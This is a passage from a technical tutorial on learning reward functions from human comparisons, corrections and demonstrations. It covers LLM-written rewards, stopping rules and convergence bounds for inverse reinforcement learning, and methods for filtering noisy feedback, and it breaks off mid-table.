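Waiting until all the actions are available helps because when one action is better than two others, the order of those two doesn't matter. In tests on random MDPs, adding reward levels increased the number of questions much more than adding states did.

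A simulated user can easily compare 7.56 plain cells with 9.41, but a person would probably find that harder than comparing two recordings. The algorithm also treats every answer as correct, so it never removes the false constraint that a wrong answer adds.

### Learning weights for known objectives

Sometimes the developer can write a reward for each objective, such as speed or scenery, and only the user's weights are unknown. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, find these weights by having the user compare whole policies:

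1. Compute the best policy for each objective, and let the user pick a favourite, π₁, through comparisons.
2. Add policies until their value vectors, which list the expected total for each objective, span those of all policies. This takes no questions.
3. For each added policy π, find the probability α at which the user can't distinguish π from a mixture that follows π₁ with probability α and otherwise does nothing. Then w·V(π) = α w·V(π₁), where V lists the totals. If π is worth more than π₁, dilute π instead.
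4. Solve these equations for w.

Suppose π₁ collects 10 units of speed and no scenery, π collects 10 units of scenery and no speed, and the hidden weights are 1 and 0.3. At α = 0.5 the user prefers the mixture, and at α = 0.25 the user prefers π. The program keeps halving the range, and ten answers locate α to within about 0.001.

Unlike error-free comparisons of single traces, these comparisons show how strong a user's preferences are, because the user has to weigh some chance of one outcome against another.

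With k objectives, the method needs O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons, where ε is the largest difference in value that the user fails to notice. The bound on the final policy's loss shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a user who notices differences a thousand times smaller. In the basic version, this bound can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. A variant avoids this by leaving out directions in which no policy has a large value, but the developer has to set the cut-off in advance. Both guarantees assume a known MDP and a user who is always right about differences larger than ε.

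A person can't judge a policy written as a list of states and actions. Shao and colleagues therefore convert each policy into at most k + 1 weighted traces whose weighted average value equals the policy's value. For example, the user might see that a drive takes 40 minutes in 90% of cases and three hours in the rest. A small random sample of traces could miss rare events such as crashes, which may matter most to the user.

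### Rewards rewritten by a language model

All of these methods start with fixed features or objectives. A language model can instead rewrite the whole reward as program code, including the features. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, which first appeared in 2024, use this approach with comparisons. In each round:

1. The model writes six reward functions, using a description of the task and the environment's code.
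2. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward and records a video.
3. The user picks the best and worst videos.
4. The program gives the model the code of the corresponding rewards, the values of their components during training, and the changes between earlier winners. The model then writes six new rewards.

After five rounds, the user picks the best of the five winners. Yu and colleagues count the whole process as 49 comparisons, with nine in each round (five to find the best video and four to find the worst) and four for the final choice.

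Tests of ICPL used nine simulated robot tasks and a simulated user who always picked correctly. The table shows three of the harder tasks. Each figure is the highest score from five experiments.

| Method | Comparisons | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three earlier methods | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| Best of three earlier methods | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.32 |
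| 30 rewards written without feedback | – | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |

The earlier methods learned the reward from comparisons alone, while the language model began with a description of the task. Even without feedback, its rewards scored higher than those from the earlier methods on all three tasks, so most of ICPL's advantage came from the model's prior knowledge. Feedback improved the scores further, but results varied a lot between experiments.

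Comparisons were more clearly useful for making a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no obvious reward. The agents often lifted one leg first and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer passed over such a jump and chose an agent that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. Later agents bent both legs and jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final result to the best jump produced without feedback. The main drawback for the user is waiting several hours for each round of training.

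### What helps in iterative reward design

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, covers a wider range of feedback. Its benchmark, BIRD, represents each of the 14 methods as a set of choices about how to write, test, select and revise rewards. Nine methods give the language model the task's official score, and seven of these add statistics on each component of the reward. Three others work without the official score. In RDA, a second model that can interpret images rates and criticises frames from a run. A method designed for a racing game has models describe and compare clips. Text2Reward uses comments that a person writes after watching videos. The remaining two methods don't revise rewards using feedback from trained policies.

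The paper tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own generated reward during training, instead of the final version;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- ranking candidate rewards by how often their policies completed the task;
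- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

Many of the more elaborate ideas had small or unclear effects. The paper then added five simple choices to RDA, including the first one above. The other four were to have the model explain each reward's design, use a finer rating scale, show the judge the states as well as the images, and replace the current best reward only when a new one beats it. The resulting method is called ERA-U. It and ERA-S, a variant that uses the official score, ranked in the top two across 21 tasks. The search that produced ERA-U tried only 24 combinations on four tasks, and the ranking held when the paper excluded those tasks.

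BIRD also shows that feedback isn't always necessary. On seven of ten tasks, with a budget of 16 candidate rewards, writing them all at once worked about as well as writing them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, the single batch did worst.

The learned rewards also didn't become more like the official ones, even though the policies improved. The paper measured the distance between the two rewards, ignoring differences in scale and shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and task, this distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. A developer who needs a reward that will transfer to another environment therefore shouldn't assume that more rounds will produce one.

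Written feedback from a model also depends on the information the model receives. In one run, a robot scratched a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A model judging only from video could easily miss this.

Unlike a likelihood update, rewriting the reward can contradict earlier feedback. Two of the methods in BIRD partly address this. CARD checks that a new reward ranks stored successes above failures before training on it. R* has a language model write the reward's terms, then uses the logistic likelihood to refit their numerical parameters to comparisons. These comparisons come from programs that the language model wrote, but a simulated user could supply them instead.

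Written explanations can also improve an ordinary comparison. In the first worked update, the depot weight fell slightly, though the user cared only about the mud. If the user adds "because of the mud", the program can leave the depot weight unchanged. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) collects this kind of information by asking people to say which features they prefer and describe their preferences, in addition to choosing the better of two examples.

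### Information and effort per answer

A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits of information and a comparison at most 1 bit, but human error can remove the scores' advantage. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven judgement tasks to 100 online workers. Some workers scored the items and others compared them in pairs. To measure both groups the same way, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons. The table shows the four visual and knowledge tasks that had known answers.

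| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. The difference in time is less conclusive, because people who saw the items in pairs probably gave about half as many answers. The time per answer would then be similar for circles and ages. With videos, the advantage can even reverse, as in the study by White and colleagues, because each comparison requires watching two.

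Whether a comparison or a score gives more information depends on how noisy the answers are. In the earlier field example, with possible mud weights of −0.3 and 0, comparing the direct and dry routes yielded 0.30 bits. Scoring the direct route from 1 to 10 yields 0.73 bits if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.14 bits if it is 3. Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot study in which people answer a few questions of each kind whose correct answers are already known. Comparisons are better if their errors are rare enough.

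Language models also seem to judge somewhat better when they compare items. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), two models judged nearly 4,900 news records. Comparing pairs instead of scoring each record raised their agreement with human rankings by up to 4 percentage points, though in some cases it made no difference.

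The information in a comparison also depends on the pair. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) show in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* that pairs close in value are the most useful for recovering the whole reward under the logistic rule. Estimating the gap in value between two traces takes about 25 times as many repeated answers when the user picks the same trace 99% of the time as when the pair is evenly matched. Close pairs slowed learning in *Programming by Feedback*, but that work had a different goal. Akrour and colleagues wanted a good policy from a few answers, while Drago and colleagues want accurate rewards everywhere and assume that repeated answers have independent errors.

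A correction can carry much more information than a comparison, because the user chooses from all the possible traces instead of two. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) calls the small amount of information per comparison an important limitation, though comparing requires no skill in controlling the robot. But corrections can be tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while another 12 who corrected a robot by moving its arm rated it at 31.7.

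More options don't always make an answer more informative. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs an environment with a few risky options and many safer ones, in which either demonstrations or comparisons can be more informative, depending on the settings. An imperfect demonstrator may pick one of the many safe options almost at random, while a comparison can be limited to the two options that matter.

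## When to stop, and whether the loop converges

Any of these update rules can run for another round, so the developer has to decide when to stop. To stop at convergence, the developer has to specify what must converge, because the reward weights, the policy, the policy's value under the hidden reward, and the feedback can each converge without the others.

### What can settle

The policy can stop changing while the weights are still changing. In the field example, the mud weight can go from −0.1 to −5 and the robot will still take the dry route.

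The weights can also converge while the policy keeps changing. Suppose the learned mud weight swings above and below −0.081, where the two routes tie, and the swings get smaller each round. The weight converges, but the robot keeps switching routes, and the policy's value under the hidden reward jumps between 0.22 and 0.59.

If the field had two equally good dry routes, the policy could alternate between them forever while its value stayed at 0.59. A loop that stops only when the policy is unchanged would then never end, unless the planner always breaks ties the same way.

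Feedback can stop while the policy is still wrong, as with the user who doesn't mind mud but only ever sees the dry route. It can also continue after the policy is right. For example, the Mistake teacher, with its 10% error rate, has only a 35% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row.

### What each stopping limit guarantees

| Stopping limit | Guarantee | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on rounds | The loop ends | Says nothing about quality |
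| Feedback budget | The user's effort has a limit | Says nothing about quality |
| Unchanged policy | None about regret | The loop may have settled on a wrong route |
| Margin t ≤ ε | One of the stored policies comes within ε of the expert | The expert may be poor |
| Worst-case regret ≤ δ | No policy is better by more than δ under any reward still possible | Expensive to compute, and one wrong answer can rule out the true reward |
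| Value stated by an expert | The agent eventually reaches this value, if it is achievable | The expert has to know a realistic value |

The margin rule, from Abbeel and Ng, can fail to stop the loop. The program estimates the expert's feature expectations from a limited number of traces, so there may be no policy that matches the estimate exactly. In that case, the margin levels off at the distance between the estimate and the nearest achievable feature expectations. If ε is smaller than this distance, the loop runs forever, so this rule also needs a cap on rounds.

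### Stopping on worst-case regret

For someone who wants a good policy, the most direct stopping rule is a limit on worst-case regret. Regan and Boutilier reduce this regret by asking whether the reward for an action in a state is at least b, the midpoint of the reward's remaining possible range, so either answer halves that range.

Suppose the mud weight could be anything from −0.3 to 0, which gives the dry route a worst-case regret of 0.14. The program asks whether the weight is at least −0.15, and the user says no. The dry route is best for every weight from −0.3 to −0.15, so its worst-case regret is now zero. The loop can stop after one question, with half of the original range left.

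To choose a question, the program multiplies the width of each range by how often the robot would visit that state and take that action. It uses the visits of either the current policy or the rival policy that causes the worst-case regret, whichever gives the larger product. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. The worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions mainly helped prove it.

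When the questions ended, the method had found an optimal policy, but the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the reward was undetermined. This is fine unless the developer wants to use the reward elsewhere. Always halving the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% of the original, but reduced the regret more slowly.

The main difficulty is computation. *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) cites a proof that computing minimax regret is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier's faster approximation had an average error well under 10%, but it gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, so a loop that stops when the approximation falls below δ could stop too early. It's safer to use the approximation to choose questions and the exact calculation to decide when to stop.

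Alizadeh and colleagues avoid this calculation. Their program first builds an approximate list of all the policies that could be optimal for some reward. The user then compares two policies at a time, and the program picks the pair on which 1,000 randomly drawn weight vectors are most evenly split. Earlier answers settle many pairs without a question, and the questions stop when every pair is settled. The same list works for any number of users, so this approach suits a product that has to learn many people's preferences.

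### Reaching a value the expert has stated

Sometimes an expert knows how well a system should perform but not how to achieve it. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) use that expected performance to detect a wrong reward. Their rewards depend on what happened earlier in a run. In one task, an agent earns more for buying equipment if it has already found a treasure map. They represent the reward as a Mealy machine, which has finitely many internal states. Each observation produces a reward and may move the machine to another state.

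The agent knows the transition probabilities and learns the machine as follows:

1. It acts until it has experienced certain sequences of observations and recorded the rewards. A standard algorithm for learning automata, called L*, chooses the sequences.
2. It builds a machine that fits the records, then computes the best policy and its predicted average reward per step.
3. If the prediction is below the expert's value, the machine must be wrong. The agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample, meaning a reward that the machine did not predict.
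4. Otherwise, it follows the policy unless a counterexample turns up.
5. After a counterexample, it goes back to step 1.

Rens and colleagues prove that if the stated value is achievable, the agent will eventually earn at least that much with probability 1. The proof relies on the fact that L* needs no more counterexamples than the true machine has states. After that many restarts, the learned machine is correct, and its best policy reaches any achievable value.

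If the expert's value is too high, the agent keeps looking for counterexamples forever, even when its machine is already correct. If the value is too low, a wrong machine can pass the test, and the agent may never discover a better policy. Rens and colleagues chose values somewhat below the optimum, such as 9 in the treasure task, where the optimum was 9.884. They could compute the optimum because they knew the true machine, but a real expert would have to guess.

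The method also needs exact rewards, a way to reset the environment, and a lot of feedback. L* queried 835 sequences in the treasure task and 6,060 in an office delivery task. The environment supplied these rewards automatically, but a person could not answer that many queries.

### Why the projection algorithm must end

Abbeel and Ng prove that their loop always reaches the margin ε if the expert's feature expectations are known exactly. They show that each round reduces the program's distance from the expert by at least a certain fraction. Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to the expert's feature expectations μ_E, and let L be the largest possible distance between the feature expectations of two policies.

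1. The new policy is optimal for weights that point from μ̄ to μ_E. In that direction, it gets at least as far as the expert.
2. It may also be off to one side, by at most L.
3. The program moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new policy. In the worst case, the new policy is level with the expert and L to the side. A right triangle with sides d and L then gives a new distance of dL / √(d² + L²).

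Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most L / √(L² + ε²) until it reaches ε. With k features between 0 and 1, every discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so L is at most √k / (1 − γ). Counting the rounds needed to get from there to ε gives

rounds = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

For 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 5.6 million rounds, ignoring the constant. Values in this problem can reach 100, so ε = 1 is not a strict target. Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments had the same number of features and the same γ, but their plots cover only 30 rounds. (The plots multiply distances by 1 − γ, so ε = 1 appears there as 0.01.)

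### Projection as the Frank-Wolfe method

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) helps explain this gap by showing that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. In each round, the method finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the downhill direction, then moves part of the way there.

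Here the function is ½‖μ − μ_E‖², and the set contains the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures. The downhill direction at μ̄ is μ_E − μ̄, which is the weight vector the projection algorithm uses. Finding the furthest point in that direction means computing the optimal policy for those weights.

The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe gives a bound of order L²/ε², without the logarithm. With L = 800, the worst case for 64 features, this is 640,000 rounds. Each cell of the grid belongs to exactly one of 64 regions, so every policy's feature totals add up to 100, and the totals of any two policies are at most 141 apart. This lowers the bound to 20,000 rounds.

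The remaining gap exists because the bound must hold for every set of that size, including shapes that make the method very slow. Frank-Wolfe is much faster if the target lies well inside the set. But an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary, so the faster rate doesn't apply.

Zahavy and colleagues also propose a faster version. Ordinary steps shrink the weights of all earlier policies by the same fraction, so a bad policy from an early round fades slowly. The faster version can instead take an "away step", which moves weight off the worst stored policy. The number of rounds needed then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². In tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps clearly reduced the distance to the expert faster.

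However, their bound also depends on a geometric constant C, which they don't know how to estimate from the MDP. If C were 1, the bound for the 64-feature example would be about 68 million rounds, worse than the original.

### Bounds for the other update rules

The bound for Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights algorithm grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The table compares the methods for the same example, ignoring constants.

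| Method | Order of the bound | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, original analysis | k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)) | 5.6 million |
| Projection, as Frank-Wolfe | k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) | 640,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | ln k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) | 42,000 |

Including Syed and Schapire's constants raises the figure of 42,000 to 1.7 million. None of these figures would make a sensible cap on rounds, and the formulas are more useful for showing how the work grows. For example, halving ε quadruples the multiplicative weights bound.

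Syed and Schapire's theorem also shows when more rounds won't help. Before calculating the number of rounds, the developer has to subtract several errors from ε, including the planner's error and 2/(1 − γ) times the error in representing the reward with the chosen features. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 200, so if the features miss the hidden reward by 0.005 in some state, the developer has to subtract 1 for this error alone. If ε = 1, that leaves nothing, and the theorem gives no guarantee however long the loop runs.

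Coactive learning has a different kind of bound, which limits the average regret over T rounds. Suppose the program starts with zero weights, and every correction removes at least a fraction α of the shown trace's regret. The shown trace was the best one under the current weights, so the update cannot point in the direction of those weights. If no trace's feature totals have a length greater than B, the weight vector's length is therefore at most 2B√T after T updates. Meanwhile, every update moves the weights towards the hidden weights w* by an amount that depends on the regret removed. Combining the two gives

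average regret ≤ 2B‖w*‖ / (α√T)

If corrections remove half as much of the regret, the same guarantee takes four times as many rounds. The bound guarantees only that the policies were good on average, so a loop that stops at round T could stop on a bad one.

### Changing the task between rounds

Behaviour in a single task leaves the reward ambiguous. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this by changing the task. The user's reward in each task is θ + R, where θ is hidden and stays the same across tasks, and R is a task reward that the agent knows. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking, while θ rewards courtesy to other drivers.

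If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Suppose a user standing in mud can either stay there forever or leave for a place worth 0, and the hidden mud weight is −0.3.

- With no task reward, the user leaves, so the weight is at most 0.
- With a task reward of 0.5 for mud, the user stays, so the weight is at least −0.5.
- With a task reward of 0.25, the user leaves, so the weight is at most −0.25.

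Each demonstration halves the range. The agent can run this search for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. Because the search measures the reward against the known task reward, it also finds the reward's scale, which a single task can't determine.

Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then have it propose a policy for each task, and the user demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. After a mistake, the demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a new, smaller one around the rest. With d unknown weights, the total number of mistakes is at most

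2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

With ε = 0.1 in the paper's scaled units, this allows 48 mistakes for two weights and about 48,000 for 64 weights. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. An agent that gets the same easy task a thousand times may make no mistakes and still fail on the first new task. If no possible task could produce another mistake, the estimate would be within ε of θ, but a developer can't establish this by waiting. A long run without complaints is good evidence only if the tasks have varied.

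Amin and colleagues also recommend that a user who demonstrates single traces start each correction from the state where the agent went wrong. If the user starts from the beginning of the task instead, the new trace may never reach that state, in which case the agent learns nothing about its mistake.

### Updating the policy and the reward together

All the round counts so far assume that the program computes an optimal policy in every round, which is slow in large problems. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, by Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), the program instead improves the policy just once in each round. It then samples one trace from that policy and one from the expert, and moves the reward weights by a small multiple of the difference in feature totals. No user takes part after the demonstrations.

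The policy can lag behind the reward, so that the program compares the expert with a policy that isn't optimal for the current weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore make the reward change more slowly than the policy. They prove that the loop comes within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, in a number of steps that grows with 1/ε². If the reward is linear, every stationary point is a global optimum, but if it is a neural network, the loop may settle on a reward that is only locally the best fit.

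Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, point out that the 2022 algorithm needs exact action values and infinitely long traces. Their own version estimates both from simulated runs, which it ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. It has two guarantees:

- About 1/ε² samples are enough to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, apart from any error in the features.
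- About 1/ε⁴ samples are enough to make the optimal policy for the learned reward ε-close to the expert's, measured by the probabilities they give to actions.

Making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples for the reward guarantee, but 10,000 times as many for the policy guarantee. Both guarantees require a simulator that can start from any state and action. The reward's step size depends on the total number of rounds, so the developer has to choose the maximum number of rounds before starting.

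*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) analyzes a loop for training language models from comparisons. In each round, the user compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The program refits the reward to all the comparisons so far and adds a bonus to responses whose reward is uncertain. It then computes the policy that maximizes this optimistic reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

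Wu and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds grows only with log T, so the average regret per round shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. Regret grows this slowly because the penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward adds regret proportional to the square of the error. But their regret includes the penalty, so it doesn't measure the loss in hidden reward alone. The result also assumes that the true reward is on a finite list of candidates, and it covers only single responses, not tasks with several steps and uncertain transitions.

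In their simulations, a version without the bonus was also competitive. The penalty keeps the policy partly random, which already provides some exploration. A planner that always returns one fixed route doesn't get this exploration.

### A stopping procedure

A practical rule has to combine several limits, because the guarantees rest on conditions that a developer often can't check.

1. Before the first round, choose an acceptable regret ε, a cap on rounds and a feedback budget. Reserve part of the budget for the check in step 4.
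2. After each round, record the policy, the weights and the user's complaints. Store every policy, since the last one may not be the best.
3. Estimate the worst-case regret. In a small MDP, compute it exactly. Otherwise, draw about 20 weight vectors that fit the feedback, put them on a common scale, plan for each one, and calculate how much the current policy loses under it. The largest loss is an optimistic estimate, because the sample can miss the worst reward. Continue until it stays below ε for several rounds.
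4. Freeze the reward and check the policy with fresh traces. Pair each trace of the current policy with a rival trace from the same starting state. Take the rivals from the best policies for the sampled weights and from runs with random actions, and include starting states that the user has not seen.
5. If the user prefers too many of the rivals, add these answers to the data and resume the loop. Use new traces for the next check.
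6. If the cap or the budget runs out first, report that the loop did not converge. Return the stored policy with the smallest estimated worst-case regret under the latest feedback.

If the user makes no errors and prefers none of the rivals in 30 independent pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that the user would prefer fewer than 10% of such rivals. With 60 pairs, the limit is 5%. A user who reverses one answer in ten would choose about three rivals in 30 by mistake even if the policy were perfect, so the developer has to allow for the error rate. If the robot's moves can fail, a good policy can also lose a comparison through bad luck. Showing several traces of each policy makes this less likely.

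With a simulated user, the developer can test the stopping rule. The loop should not use the true regret to decide when to stop, since it won't be available with real users. But the developer can let some runs continue well past the point where the rule would have stopped them, then plot the true regret. The rule stops too early if the regret keeps falling after that point, and wastes the user's time if the regret levelled off long before it.

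## What wrong feedback does to the result

A user who reverses one answer in ten complicates the stopping test, but such errors do limited harm if they are random, because they cancel out as the user answers more questions. More answers don't correct systematic errors. If tall grass hides some of the mud, a user who judges from video overlooks that mud every time, and further answers only make the program more confident in the wrong reward.

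### Random reversals

Suppose the user would prefer trace A to trace B with probability p, and a slip reverses each answer with probability e. The share of answers that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, most answers still favor the better trace, which preserves the true order. At one half the answers carry no information, and above it the majority is wrong.

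Reversing a fraction e of the answers multiplies the better trace's lead by 1 − 2e. The random variation in a win rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers. The table shows how many answers are needed for the majority to be right about 95% of the time. On the clear pair, the user is right except when an answer is reversed. The close pair compares the dry route with the same route plus a wasted step, and a logistic user with β = 6 gets it right 59% of the time.

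| Reversed answers | 1/(1 − 2e)² | Answers, clear pair | Answers, close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3 | 135 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 15 | 550 |
| 40% | 25 | 65 | 2,200 |

The formula is accurate for the close pair but understates the growth for the clear pair, where one answer is enough if the user never makes a mistake.

A program seldom has to repeat a question, because errors can also cancel across different pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free answer. These errors stayed the same throughout training. The trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that noisy answers require larger samples to show the trend clearly.

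Reversed answers make the user's preference look weaker, even when they leave the order of the routes unchanged. Suppose the user compares the direct and dry routes any number of times, with β = 6 and 10% of the answers reversed. The dry route wins 82% of the answers instead of 90%. With the depot weight fixed at 1, an ordinary logistic fit then gives a mud weight of −0.23 instead of −0.30. The robot still takes the dry route on the original field. But on the flooded field, the dry route is best only if the mud weight is below −0.24, so the robot goes through the mud.

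Including the slips in the likelihood fixes this:

P(A over B) = e + (1 − 2e) / (1 + exp(−β w·x))

This formula also limits the influence of any single answer, because no answer can have a probability below e. The developer has to know e, and answers about a single pair can't distinguish frequent slips from a low β. Adding a few very easy questions makes it possible to estimate e, because a logistic user almost never gets them wrong, so almost all errors on them are slips.

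### Results by type of teacher

Lee and colleagues trained agents with each of their six simulated teachers, using two learning methods and ten runs per setting. The better method, PEBBLE, first lets the agent explore without a reward, then relabels all the agent's past experience whenever the learned reward changes. The Mistake and Stoc teachers harmed both methods the most.

On the four-legged walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers produced better agents than the Oracle. A likely reason is that the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the fit then pushes their rewards apart, whereas a tie keeps them close. Ties also did no visible harm when the program chose its questions by uncertainty, which led to more ties than random selection but gave higher returns.

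Cheng and colleagues later published results for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The walking columns show the total reward per run, and the robot arm columns show the success rate. The Mistake teacher here reverses 30% of its answers instead of 10%.

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
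| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistake, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Many of the differences between the first four rows could be due to chance, because each row averages only five runs and the standard deviations on hammering exceed 30 percentage points. The drop in the last row is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

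The Myopic teacher's errors are systematic, but they did little damage, probably because the end of a walking clip tends to look like the rest of it. A teacher who mostly remembers the end would do more harm in a task where the penalties come early, such as a route with mud at the start.

### Filtering out suspect answers

One standard remedy for wrong labels is label smoothing, which trains the reward to predict each answer with 95% probability instead of 100%. Lee and colleagues found that it barely helped. RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead looks for the wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that contradicts the current reward is suspect. If the current reward gives the user's answer a probability P, RIME computes −ln P, which is high for surprising answers, and handles the answer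 accordingly:

- below a lower threshold, it uses the answer;
- above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, which means P is below 0.001, it reverses the answer and uses that;
- in between, it leaves the answer out of the update.

The lower threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + b·s

where ρ is the largest loss among the trusted answers at the last update. If every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ, its probability is at least exp(−ρ). The reversed answer then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and the negative logarithm of this is about −ln ρ + ρ/2. The last term adds tolerance, because new behaviour can make even correct answers look surprising. Here s is the standard deviation of the values of −ln P, and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.5, RIME keeps any answer with a probability above 4% at first and above 11% later.

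A filter that starts with a bad reward will accept wrong answers. RIME therefore trains the reward network before any feedback arrives, using the bonus the agent receives for exploring new states. This also prevents a sudden loss of skill when the agent switches from exploring to learning from the user.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three walking and running tasks and three robot arm tasks, with five error rates up to 30% and ten runs per setting. Averaged over the error rates, RIME beat PEBBLE on five tasks and tied with it on the sixth. On the four tasks in the table above, RIME raised the scores in the last row to 741, 301, 80% and 59%. A simpler filter, which drops the answers with the largest losses up to a limit of 30%, reached 572, 295, 74% and 38%. Much of the gain therefore comes from simply discarding suspect answers, though the simpler filter had the advantage of a limit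 equal to the true error rate.

Even with filtering, a higher error rate requires more feedback. By the formula above, raising the share of reversed answers from 10% to 30% should require four times as many answers. In the hammering task, RIME succeeded in 47% of runs with 20,000 answers at a 10% error rate. At a 30% error rate, it succeeded in 2% of runs with 20,000 answers and 59% with 80,000. This agrees with the formula, but with standard deviations above 40 points, the agreement could be due to chance.

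RIME also worked with feedback from five students who had no background in robotics. They gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward written by experts. The robot learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random reversals, the 100 answers would have been worth about four correct ones, hardly enough to teach a backflip. More likely, the students disagreed with the experts mainly on close pairs, or cared about something the experts' reward left out.

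The most notable successor is *TREND*, from May 2025, which filters comparisons made by models that judge images. It trains three reward networks that select reliable comparisons for one another, and it adds a few expert demonstrations, which matter because they provide evidence from outside the comparisons. *TREND* has not clearly replaced RIME, which Li and colleagues still described in January 2026 as the state of the art for uniform random errors.

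Errors that depend on the traces are harder for any such filter to catch. If the user overlooks mud in tall grass every time, the wrong answers are consistent, and the reward network learns them as a general pattern. A rare correct answer then looks like an error, and RIME may discard or even reverse it.

### Feedback with a different meaning

Feedback can also mislead a program when the user makes no mistake at all. Suppose the user gives a number after each move. It might be the reward for that move, approval (1 if the user would have made the same move, otherwise 0), or the improvement over the robot's current behaviour. Researchers call the improvement the advantage:

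A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the value of taking action a and then continuing as usual, and V is the value of the current policy. In the field, if the robot completes whichever route it starts, the feedback on its first move would be as follows.

| First move | Reward | Approval | Improvement, if it now takes the mud | Improvement, if it now stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the mud | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
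| Onto the dry route | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |

The same good move can earn feedback of 0, 1 or 0.37, depending on what the feedback is taken to mean. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed how four algorithms behave under each meaning.

| Algorithm | Reward | Approval | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Fails | Works with enough exploration | Unclear |
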